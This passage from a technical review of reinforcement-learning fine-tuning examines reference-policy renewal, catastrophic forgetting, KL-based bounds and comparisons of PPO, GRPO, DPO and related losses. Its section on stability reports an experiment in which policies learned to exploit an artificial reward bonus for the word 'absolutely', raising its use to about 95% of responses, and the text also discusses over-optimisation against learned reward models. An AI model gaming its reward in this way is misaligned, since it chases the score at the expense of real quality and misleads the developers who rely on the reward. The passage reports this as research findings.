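To count as "close enough" with $C = 6$ and a hundred rounds, the policy's KL divergence from each round's exact optimum must be at most about $5\times10^{-8}$. Huang and colleagues point out that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, which is unlikely to get that close. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets can meet the condition in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, if the model's features are frozen and both the log-probabilities (up to normalisation) and the rewards are linear in those features. The theory also treats each response as a single choice.

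Their analysis relates the penalty coefficient β to the clipping interval. To guarantee that each round's optimum is left unclipped, the interval must extend at least from $\exp(-2R/\beta)$ to $\exp(2R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 roughly matches a β of ten times $R$, far above the values that developers use. The comparison is loose because PPO clips ratios for individual tokens, while the ratios here are for whole responses.

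Squared-loss methods such as REBEL update the reference policy without an explicit penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 did the same but used the average reward in place of the unknown normaliser. This substitution adds a term to the loss that grows with the square of the policy's divergence from the current reference, so even a perfect fit moves the policy less than the exact update would.

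The only experiment is a simulation with exact gradients on a variant of the constructed problem, where resets every hundred steps avoided the long plateau seen in plain policy-gradient training. The most important limitation is that the theory takes the reward as given. Reaching the highest reward is the goal when a verifier is accurate, but doing so efficiently with a learned reward model is over-optimisation, so a guarantee that resets lead to the highest-scoring responses is not reassuring in that case.

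### Renewal with a decay term

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a kind of renewal that never drops the original reference. In each round, the new reference is a mixture of the current policy, with share α, and a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with share $1-\alpha$. The mixture averages log-probabilities. With IPO's exact solution, each round becomes

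$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \alpha \log \pi_t + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\, s_t + \text{const},$$

where $s_t$ is each response's chance of being preferred to one drawn from the sampling distribution. The factor α is an explicit decay term. Whatever the policy learned in one round shrinks by this factor in every later round, unless new comparisons renew it.

If the scores $s$ stayed the same, the contributions would add up to $1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\alpha)$, and the policy would settle at

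$$\log \pi_\infty = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{s}{\beta(1-\alpha)} + \text{const}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the policy can move no further than the optimum for penalty β/5, however many rounds are run. Full renewal reaches that point after five rounds and then moves past it. TR-DPO's similar-looking soft renewal has no such limit, because the original model's share of its average gradually shrinks towards zero.

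In practice the scores change because developers collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. Let λ be the share of these responses in the sampling distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that two things can then go wrong.

If people's preferences form a consistent ranking, with stronger preferences between responses further apart in rank, the policy concentrates on the top response. With full renewal ($\alpha = 1$), its entropy falls to zero. With $\alpha < 1$, some variety remains, but it shrinks as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds. In their update, however, the fixed reference keeps its full weight in the long run whenever $\alpha < 1$, although the preference term can become large enough to outweigh it.

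If preferences form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, the policy can chase the current winner indefinitely. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. Starting near equal probabilities, the policy oscillates without settling if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

Full renewal always meets this condition if any sampling is on-policy. With 70% preferences, $\beta = 1$ and purely on-policy sampling, the policy oscillates only if α is above 0.993. With $\beta = 0.1$, it oscillates even if the reference never changes. The policy converges for any preferences when α plus a term proportional to λ/β is below 1.

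Chen and colleagues simulated the process on preferences among four responses, built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. In one cyclic example, the policy converged with $\alpha = 0.45$ and a small $\lambda/\beta$, but oscillated when they doubled $\alpha$ or raised $\lambda/\beta$ twentyfold. Across 4,924 consistent rankings, larger values of either $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ drove the final entropy toward zero. Only 118 cases were cyclic, and some of those cycles may be artificial, because the simulation compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and coherence for another. The simulations used no language model and solved every round exactly. Real updates stop well short of the optimum, so concentration and oscillation would probably take longer to appear.

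## Do smaller policy changes preserve earlier abilities?

Researchers usually measure catastrophic forgetting by testing a model on unrelated benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The drop in score alone can be misleading, because a model that learns nothing new usually keeps its earlier abilities. A fair comparison of two methods therefore measures how much forgetting each causes when both reach the same score on the new task.

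### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made this comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning runs used binary rewards from a verifier or the simulator, and no reference penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts, with correct answers from other models such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

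Shenfeld and colleagues measured the language model's earlier abilities with six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot's by whether it could still open and close drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those within two points of the best available trade-off between new and old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Supervised runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

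A benchmark score can also fall because a model has learned a new answer format. To check for this, the team compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the original model, where 1 means the same structure, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, at similar accuracy on the new task.

### KL on the new task as a predictor

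The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. A developer can measure it without any data from earlier tasks. In the language-model runs, a quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The fit was closer in a toy experiment that was small enough to repeat hundreds of times. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a three-layer network to label pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct, so many different policies were perfect. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence,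 supervised and reinforcement-learning runs fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. The KL divergence in the opposite direction accounted for 93%, so the direction hardly mattered. Measures of change in the network's weights or activations accounted for at most 58%.

The experimenters also built a supervised dataset whose labels were all correct but otherwise matched the original network's predictions as closely as possible, keeping its relative preferences among correct digits. For example, if even digits were correct for an image and the network gave 4 a probability of 30%, 8 a probability of 10% and odd digits the rest, the dataset labelled that image 4 in 75% of cases and 8 in 25%. Supervised training on this dataset caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experimenters chose the labels,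 but it comes from a very small network.

A similar dataset for a language model would contain the original model's own correct responses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on such data for instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, using a verifier to identify the correct responses. This training caused more forgetting than GRPO at similar gains on the new task. The toy result therefore does not carry over directly to language models, perhaps because two passes over a finite sample can move the policy far from the distribution that produced the sample. Generating new responses at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially.

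### Why sampling from the current policy can keep KL low

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and with a diagram 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Discarding the failures and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives a policy that uses algebra 97% of the time and diagrams 3%. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, the lowest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use diagrams could also produce a policy that always succeeds, but with a divergence of $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6.

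Reinforcement learning moves toward the first of these policies because most of the successes it samples use algebra. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with binary rewards, the policy gradient converges to the perfect policy with the lowest KL divergence. The proof assumes that each update fits the rescaled distribution almost exactly and that the family of policies has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary gradient steps favour the more common solution somewhat more than rescaling does. This makes little difference here, because even a policy that used only algebra would have a divergence of 1.20.

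The team compared four objectives on the chemistry questions to separate the effect of sampling from that of penalising incorrect responses. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on correct responses sampled from the current policy. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO used responses from other models, and SimPO also penalised incorrect ones. The two methods that sampled from the current policy had similar trade-offs and caused less forgetting than the other two.

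Sampling from the current policy does not always protect earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, training with the reinforcement-learning objective reduced its overlap with the old distribution by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the supervised objective, at equal gains. When the policy had two bell curves, it could move one to the new task and leave the other in place. The loss was then 0.12 with the supervised objective and almost zero with the reinforcement-learning objective. Chen and colleagues consider the second case closer to a language model.

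*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) treats the KL divergence of the outputs as an incomplete predictor of forgetting. It trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but taught it the new task more slowly.

### RL Forgets!

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used tasks too familiar to the models. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence: medical images, route finding, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models initially did poorly. The reward came from checking answers, with a penalty for very short responses.

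The table gives average accuracy in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average loss on the first four tasks, in percentage points:

| Method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with reference penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 13.2 |
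| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 3.0 |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting. Under GRPO, accuracy on route finding fell from 46% to 15%. But every version caused less forgetting than supervised training, so the results contradict only the stronger claim that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting entirely. The comparison with supervised training is imperfect, because the supervised models learned to answer directly while the models trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first.

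Training on several tasks in a row can cause less forgetting than this. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning, but much more when they learned by supervised training instead.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a reference penalty computed on the current task doesn't reliably help. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the drop in performance on earlier tasks from 13.6 to 8.2 points and barely affected new learning. But on the 2-billion-parameter model, it reduced new learning by 7 points and final accuracy by 2 points.

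Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), adds protection for selected parameters to GSPO. After each task, it selects the parameters that changed most, 2.5% of each weight matrix in the two larger models and 10% in the smallest. It then penalises further changes to them during later training, because they probably have the most effect on the policy's behaviour on that task. The supporting proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling weakens the link between how far a parameter moves and how important it is. The choice of parameters still mattered in practice. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, although accuracy right after each task was almost the same as with CPO.

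### A bound on the lost reward

CPO is motivated by a bound on how much reward a policy can lose on an old task. Let $\pi_{\text{before}}$ be the policy before the new training, $J_{\text{old}}$ the expected reward on the old task, $B$ the range of possible rewards and $H$ the maximum response length in tokens. Then

$$\big|J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{before}}) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

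Here $\bar D$ is the average per-token KL divergence from the earlier policy to the new one, measured on old-task prompts with responses sampled from the earlier policy. The derivation first bounds the change in expected reward by $B$ times the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. That KL divergence is $H\bar D$.

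With a reward range of 1 and responses of 500 tokens, an average KL of 0.0001 per token bounds the loss of reward at 0.16. At 0.01 per token the bound is 1.58. Since the loss can never exceed 1, the bound is informative only below 0.004 per token. Policies can move much further than that before the damage is obvious. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on GSM8K and found that helpfulness dropped consistently once KL reached about 0.3 per token. Larger models forgot less in those experiments, unlike in *RL's Razor*.

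The bound and *RL's Razor* also measure KL divergence on different prompts. If a developer trains a model on emails to professors and worries about its arithmetic, *RL's Razor* measures the divergence on the emails, while the bound uses the divergence on the arithmetic problems. The two values can differ widely, because a change in shared parameters may affect one kind of prompt much more than the other. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is a good proxy only when the tasks are similar. They measured KL on the old tasks and found it much lower under CPO than under GSPO. This result fits their explanation, but it doesn't contradict the correlation in *RL's Razor*, which concerns KL on the new task.

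### Forgetting between supervised and preference training

The two usual stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference learning, can also undo each other. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on human preference data and with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4. When the supervised stage came second, the DPO loss rose again. DPO's saturating loss and reference policy could not prevent this, because supervised training uses neither. If DPO comes second, its reference is the supervised model, but its loss compares the model being trained with that reference only on the preference data.

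Fernando and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy, there are datasets on which training on one objective and then the other never approaches the best compromise between the two, however long each stage lasts. The proof doesn't show how common such datasets are.

Their remedy is to train on both objectives together. ALRIGHT chooses one at random at each step, with fixed probabilities. MAXRIGHT chooses the one with the larger weighted distance from its optimum, so it needs estimates of both optima in advance. Computing both losses at every step also works, but on Pythia-1B it increased the running time by more than 50%, while alternating between them added little.

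On Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 Turbo chose the sequentially trained models' answers over those in the preference dataset 57% to 66% of the time, depending on how training was divided between the stages. It chose the three joint methods' answers 82% to 88% of the time. All methods scored between 72% and 76% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Joint training works by keeping the earlier objective in use, so that the model still receives gradients from it, rather than by making the policy change less.

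### Does any experiment isolate clipping, saturation or normalisation?

None of these experiments varies only clipping, saturation or normalisation while holding performance on the new task fixed. The closest comparisons are in *RL's Razor*, where the method that trained only on correct responses had about the same trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting as GRPO. That method lacks both group normalisation and negative advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate normalisation. SimPO and ordinary supervised training also had similar trade-offs, although only SimPO's loss saturates. This comparison doesn't isolate saturation either, because SimPO also uses rejected responses. Clipping probably had little effect in these runs, because they made only one or two passes over each batch.

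*RL Forgets!* does not settle whether smaller policy changes preserve earlier abilities, because its methods differ in both clipping and normalisation and reached different accuracies on the new tasks. GSPO, for instance, lost more of its earlier abilities than GRPO, but it also learned more of the new tasks. In the reward-model runs by Çağatan and colleagues, CFPO lost less general ability, but this does not settle the question either, because they did not tune the learning rate for each method.

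The correlation between KL and forgetting does not show that smaller policy changes preserve earlier abilities, because a higher learning rate, for example, can increase both. A narrower clipping interval might reduce forgetting only by slowing learning. If so, a policy trained with it would forget as much as one trained with a wider interval once both reached the same score on the new task.

The evidence for restraining drift directly is better. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to supervised training with LoRA. The penalty substantially reduced forgetting and slightly improved learning of the new task. Combining it with approximate replay, which mixes in data meant to resemble the model's earlier training data, reduced forgetting more than sevenfold at the same level of new learning.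 Models trained with CPO also forgot far less than those trained with GSPO at nearly the same accuracy on new tasks, although both methods used the same clipping.

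## What do direct comparisons show about stability?

Papers that compare fine-tuning methods often call one of them more stable, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. A run can avoid collapse and still end very differently with another random seed. It can also reach a high reward while its answers get worse. The table lists five meanings of stability and the quantities that bear on each:

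| Meaning | Useful quantity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No collapse | Training reward over a long run | It also rises when the policy exploits a flawed reward |
| Similar results across seeds | Spread of final held-out scores | Two or three seeds barely determine a spread |
| Bounded movement | Probability ratios within a batch, KL from the reference over the whole run | Ratios start again from 1 with each batch, so they miss total drift |
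| Steady entropy | Entropy of the next-token distribution | It also stays steady if the policy learns nothing |
| Held-out quality | Human or independent judgements on unseen prompts | Judge models can share the reward model's biases |

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, showed how far training reward and quality can diverge. They added a bonus to a learned reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Neither run collapsed, but both policies learned to exploit the bonus. Within 100 training steps, the share of responses containing the word rose from 3% to 95% in one model and from 1% to 96% in another.

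A single run can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a small model with PPO at different learning rates. At a higher rate, the model reached higher accuracy sooner, but its accuracy fluctuated more and its entropy fell faster.

### Why loss curves are not comparable

The size of a training loss depends on its formula as well as on the policy. At the start of each batch, every probability ratio is 1, so PPO's objective equals the average advantage. Whitening the advantages makes that average zero, however good the policy is. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, and a squared loss with a target log-ratio of 0.2 starts at 0.04.

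The same event also changes each loss by a different amount. For example, a bad token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 40 contributes 40 to PPO's loss and 15 to the squared loss. Multiplying a loss by ten makes its curve ten times as tall but hardly changes training with AdamW. A sudden spike can still be a useful warning when a developer compares runs of the same method.

Even two runs with the same formula can be hard to compare. Lian found that DAPO's dynamic sampling raised the objective but not the accuracy. Dynamic sampling discards groups with equal rewards, which contribute zero to the reward part of the objective, so it can change the average without improving the policy.

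### Output Reset

PPO's clip abruptly cuts a token's gradient weight to zero. *OR Else*, published in July 2026, tests Output Reset, a rule that makes the weight fade out gradually.

Output Reset was originally a way to train classifiers with a squared error. If the target for the correct class is 1 and the classifier outputs 1.3, an ordinary squared error penalises it for being too confident. Output Reset moves the target to 1.3, so the error becomes zero. In the version for language models, the output is the logarithm of a token's probability ratio $\rho_t$. With $s_t = +1$ for a positive advantage and $-1$ for a negative one, the loss is

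$$\ell_t = \big[\max(0,\; \alpha - s_t \log \rho_t)\big]^2.$$

This is a one-sided squared margin loss. Tokens with an advantage of zero contribute nothing. Before a token reaches the margin $\alpha$, its gradient weight is $2s_t(\alpha - s_t\log\rho_t)$, and beyond the margin it is zero. With $\alpha = 0.2$, good tokens stop at a ratio of 1.22 and bad ones at 0.82, close to PPO's usual limits of 1.2 and 0.8. The weights compare as follows, with advantages of +1 and −1:

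| Ratio | PPO, good token | Output Reset, good token | PPO, bad token | Output Reset, bad token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −3.6 |

Like PPO, Output Reset never pulls back a token that has moved too far in the right direction. It also sets no upper limit on the weight of a token that has moved the wrong way, although that weight grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

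The rule uses only the sign of the advantage, in addition to changing the smoothness of the limit. An advantage of 0.01 therefore gives a token the same push as an advantage of 3. This protects training from a few very large estimates, but it gives full weight to estimates so close to zero that noise could have determined their sign.

### The Output Reset experiment

The *OR Else* experiments trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A learned reward model scored the responses. PPO and PPO with Output Reset shared a value model and generalised advantage estimation. GRPO and GRPO with Output Reset compared two responses per prompt. All four used LoRA, the same learning rate and four passes over each batch, and each had three seeds:

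| Method | Final reward-model score | Mean absolute log-ratio to the sampling policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.195 ± 0.110 | about 0.3–0.5 |
| PPO with Output Reset | 0.500 ± 0.158 | about 0.3–0.5 |
| GRPO | 0.488 ± 0.080 | about 5–13 |
| GRPO with Output Reset | 0.457 ± 0.027 | about 5–13 |

Output Reset raised PPO's average score by 0.305 but also increased the spread between seeds. It left GRPO's average score about the same and reduced the spread.

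With three seeds, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the PPO difference runs from just below zero to about 0.6. The smaller spread under GRPO is even weaker evidence. If the two versions had the same true spread, three runs of each would produce a ratio at least this large about one time in five. Each run's score is also the last value logged, at step 500, from a batch of only four prompts, so the spread partly reflects which prompts were in that batch.

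The scores are also hard to interpret as measures of quality. The reward model ranked only 60 to 61% of its training pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. On its Bradley-Terry scale, a score difference of 0.305 corresponds to a 58% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. No people judged the trained policies, and the prompts used to train them may overlap with those used for the reward model.

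PPO's lower score may partly reflect its settings, since the experiment did not tune each method separately. The logged time per step was also 4.4 seconds with PPO and 1.3 seconds with PPO plus Output Reset, even though the two losses need almost the same computation. The paper suggests that implementation details may explain the gap, in which case the two runs differed in more than the loss.

Output Reset may have made less difference with GRPO partly because of the group size. With two responses per group, the normalised advantages are equal and opposite in practically every group, so ignoring their size loses no information. PPO's advantages vary from token to token, so Output Reset changes how much each token counts.

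### Can the drift figures be right?

The "policy drift" column in *OR Else*'s results measures how far the policy moved from the sampling policy within a batch, not its total distance from the reference. A mean absolute log-ratio of 5 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 150, and 13 means a factor of about 440,000. The GRPO runs supposedly moved that far within four passes over a batch. The paper concludes that Output Reset does not control the policy's overall movement, which agrees with the evidence that a zero gradient on one token does not stop updates from other tokens from changing its probability.

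These figures are doubtful, however, because they conflict with the logged loss. Late in the GRPO runs with Output Reset, only about 3% of tokens were past the margin, and the logged targets imply that these tokens added about 0.2 to the average log-ratio. Nearly all the rest of the movement must have been in the wrong direction, where the loss grows with the square of the distance. An average log-ratio of 5 would therefore mean a loss above 20, but the logged loss was near zero. Either the software recorded these quantities at different points in the update or one of them is wrong. GRPO's readings were also highest during roughly the first 130 steps, even though the learning rate was still warming up for the first 50.

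If the movement was real, the reference penalty may have contributed to it. The GRPO pair added the sampled log-ratio (the k1 estimator) directly to the loss, while the PPO pair put the penalty in the reward. When the log-ratio is in the loss, its gradient is guaranteed to average to zero only if the samples are drawn from the current policy. Over repeated passes on the same samples, the penalty itself can therefore push the policy away from them.

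The two pairs also differed in their use of a value model and in maximum response length, which was 128 tokens for PPO and 64 for GRPO. The large gap in log-ratios between them is therefore not evidence that group normalisation makes a policy move further.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO with preference rewards

Early comparisons covered only DPO and PPO, not GRPO, so they are mainly of historical interest. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in dialogue and code generation. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved some abilities by up to 8%.

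Bhaskar and colleagues compared all three methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Their main question was whether a model chats better if it first writes out a plan, and they trained versions with and without this thinking step. The prompts were about 7,500 real user requests, and the scores came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on preferences. The table gives the average of three chat benchmarks for the models that think first. Other language models judged the answers, and the average can be negative because one benchmark runs from −100 to 100:

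| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, after supervised training | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base, after supervised training | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-Instruct, after supervised training | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-Instruct, after supervised training | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama base | −28.7 | −21.1 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
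| Qwen base | −20.8 | 3.7 | −19.4 | 29.0 |

With thinking, GRPO scored highest in all six rows. Without thinking, it scored highest in all but one, where PPO beat it on Llama-Instruct by 37.4 to 35.8. PPO failed to improve the Qwen base model, while DPO and GRPO both made large gains on it. PPO also failed there without thinking, so this was probably not one unlucky run. But PPO did improve the Llama base model, which suggests a problem with a particular combination of model and settings.

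DPO's lower scores may come from its training data and settings, so they can't be attributed to its saturating loss. The initial model generated all of DPO's responses before training, whereas PPO and GRPO kept generating new ones. DPO also used a different learning rate and batch size.

Reward quality mattered more than the choice between PPO and GRPO in at least one case. For the Llama base model after supervised training, switching from PPO to GRPO raised the chat score from 25.2 to 35.4. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept GRPO but changed the reward model, the score fell to 14.8 with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, and rose to 39.0 with a newer Skywork model.

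A policy could also score higher on chat while losing other abilities. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, the thinking version of Llama-Instruct scored 72.3 after supervised training. Further training lowered the score to 69.3 with DPO, 54.9 with PPO or 57.1 with GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which is poor at checking instructions such as "do not use commas". DPO may have lowered the score less simply because it changed the policy less. Bhaskar and colleagues did not tune the methods extensively or report the spread across seeds.

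### When less variation is called stability

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO for reducing social bias in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The method it calls DPO was IPO, the variant with a finite target margin, trained on fixed pairs of better and worse completions. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on bias ratings by other language models.

| Measure | Before | DPO (IPO) | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO, 2 responses | GRPO, 4 responses | GRPO, 8 responses |
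|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD, lower is better | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, lower is better | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Accuracy on BBQ, higher is better | 27.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |

BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure toxicity in free text. The BBQ questions here can't be answered from the text, so the model should say that instead of relying on a stereotype.

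The main version of GRPO, which uses four responses per prompt, did better than DPO and PPO on all three. Reddy and colleagues credit group normalisation, because groups of two responses worked much less well than groups of four or eight. With two responses, GRPO was less accurate than PPO on BBQ. But larger groups also give the policy more scored responses per prompt, and the experiment did not hold that number fixed.

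The evidence offered for GRPO's stability is that the standard deviation of rewards averaged 0.067 during GRPO training and 0.143 during PPO training. These figures don't measure variation between seeds, and a lower value isn't necessarily better, because rewards also become more alike when a policy narrows and gives nearly the same answer every time. The two figures may also not be comparable. Some training software reports GRPO's standard deviation within each group, which leaves out the differences between prompts that a figure for the whole batch would include.

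PPO's poor result may be due to a badly trained value model, whose loss fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. The rewards had standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.17, so always predicting the average reward would give a squared error of only about 0.02 to 0.03, unless the KL penalty added a lot of variance. Reddy and colleagues take the value model's poor performance as evidence that value models suit this task badly, but with one run at one learning rate, the cause could instead be the settings.

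They also interpret DPO's early plateau as a limit of training on fixed data. But the plot shows the margin between the two completions, which IPO's loss is meant to stop at a target, so the plateau could mean that training worked as intended.

A second experiment used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. GRPO again reduced toxicity most, but its BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, the worst result of the three. PPO stayed at 48.7% and DPO fell slightly to 48.3%, and both barely changed toxicity on BOLD. Both methods seem to have changed the model very little at the shared learning rate. The significance tests for Phi-2 compare answers to the test prompts from single trained models, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

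### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on checkable answers

Lian's comparison used a verifier. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, the number game, and then tested whether the training helped on other kinds of reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO, no dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
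| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO and GRPO were nearly tied on three of the tests. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even DAPO's lead there is modest relative to that error. Its lead on MMLU-Pro, a large test of knowledge and reasoning, is less likely to be due to the choice of questions. But DAPO differed from GRPO in its upper clipping limit, averaging over tokens and lack of a reference penalty, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

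Lian's other runs are more informative about stability because they changed one setting at a time. In GRPO, groups of four did better than groups of two, and groups of eight added little further improvement. The smallest groups also produced the most volatile objective and the largest KL divergence from the reference model.

The reference penalty worked best at coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01. At 0.04, it restricted the policy and accuracy fell considerably. Weaker penalties allowed more drift and larger gradients without improving accuracy. They also led to shorter responses, some with no reasoning. DAPO with two responses per prompt and no penalty performed poorly and moved far from the reference. In these runs, the penalty and the group size partly compensated for each other.

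Giving PPO an entropy bonus, which rewards more varied choices by the policy, increased the share of clipped tokens and the KL divergence but lowered accuracy over the 520 training steps.

Dynamic sampling increased the time per step by more than 25% and hindered improvement after about step 75. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only bad ones to learn from, but DAPO's rule keeps or discards all of a prompt's responses together. A different implementation or ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result, and Lian reports no spread across seeds for any of these experiments.

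### ScaleRL

The largest comparison of loss functions also used verifiable rewards. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. For each run, they fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on held-out problems as computation increased. This let them estimate the accuracy a run would eventually reach separately from how quickly it would get there, which isn't possible when runs are compared at a single training step.

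With the rest of the training recipe held fixed, CISPO and GSPO approached a higher performance ceiling than DAPO's clipped loss. The final recipe, ScaleRL, uses CISPO. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or left undivided. Most other design choices affected learning speed more than the ceiling.

Several GSPO runs diverged midway through training, so a loss with a high fitted ceiling can still be unstable. CISPO performed well in ScaleRL but collapsed in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. These results are compatible because ScaleRL includes other stabilising measures, such as higher numerical precision in the model's output layer, to reduce the mismatch between the program that generates the responses and the one that trains on them.

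### Which differences come from the update limit?

The set-ups determine how much each comparison can show about the limit itself:

| Study | Model | Data | Reward | Tuning | Seeds | Stability measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OR Else* | Llama, 1B | hh-rlhf | Learned from human preferences | Shared settings | 3 | Seed spread, log-ratio | Output Reset raised PPO's score, not GRPO's |
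| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | User requests | Learned from preferences | Little | No spread reported | Held-out chat scores | GRPO usually best, PPO failed on one base model |
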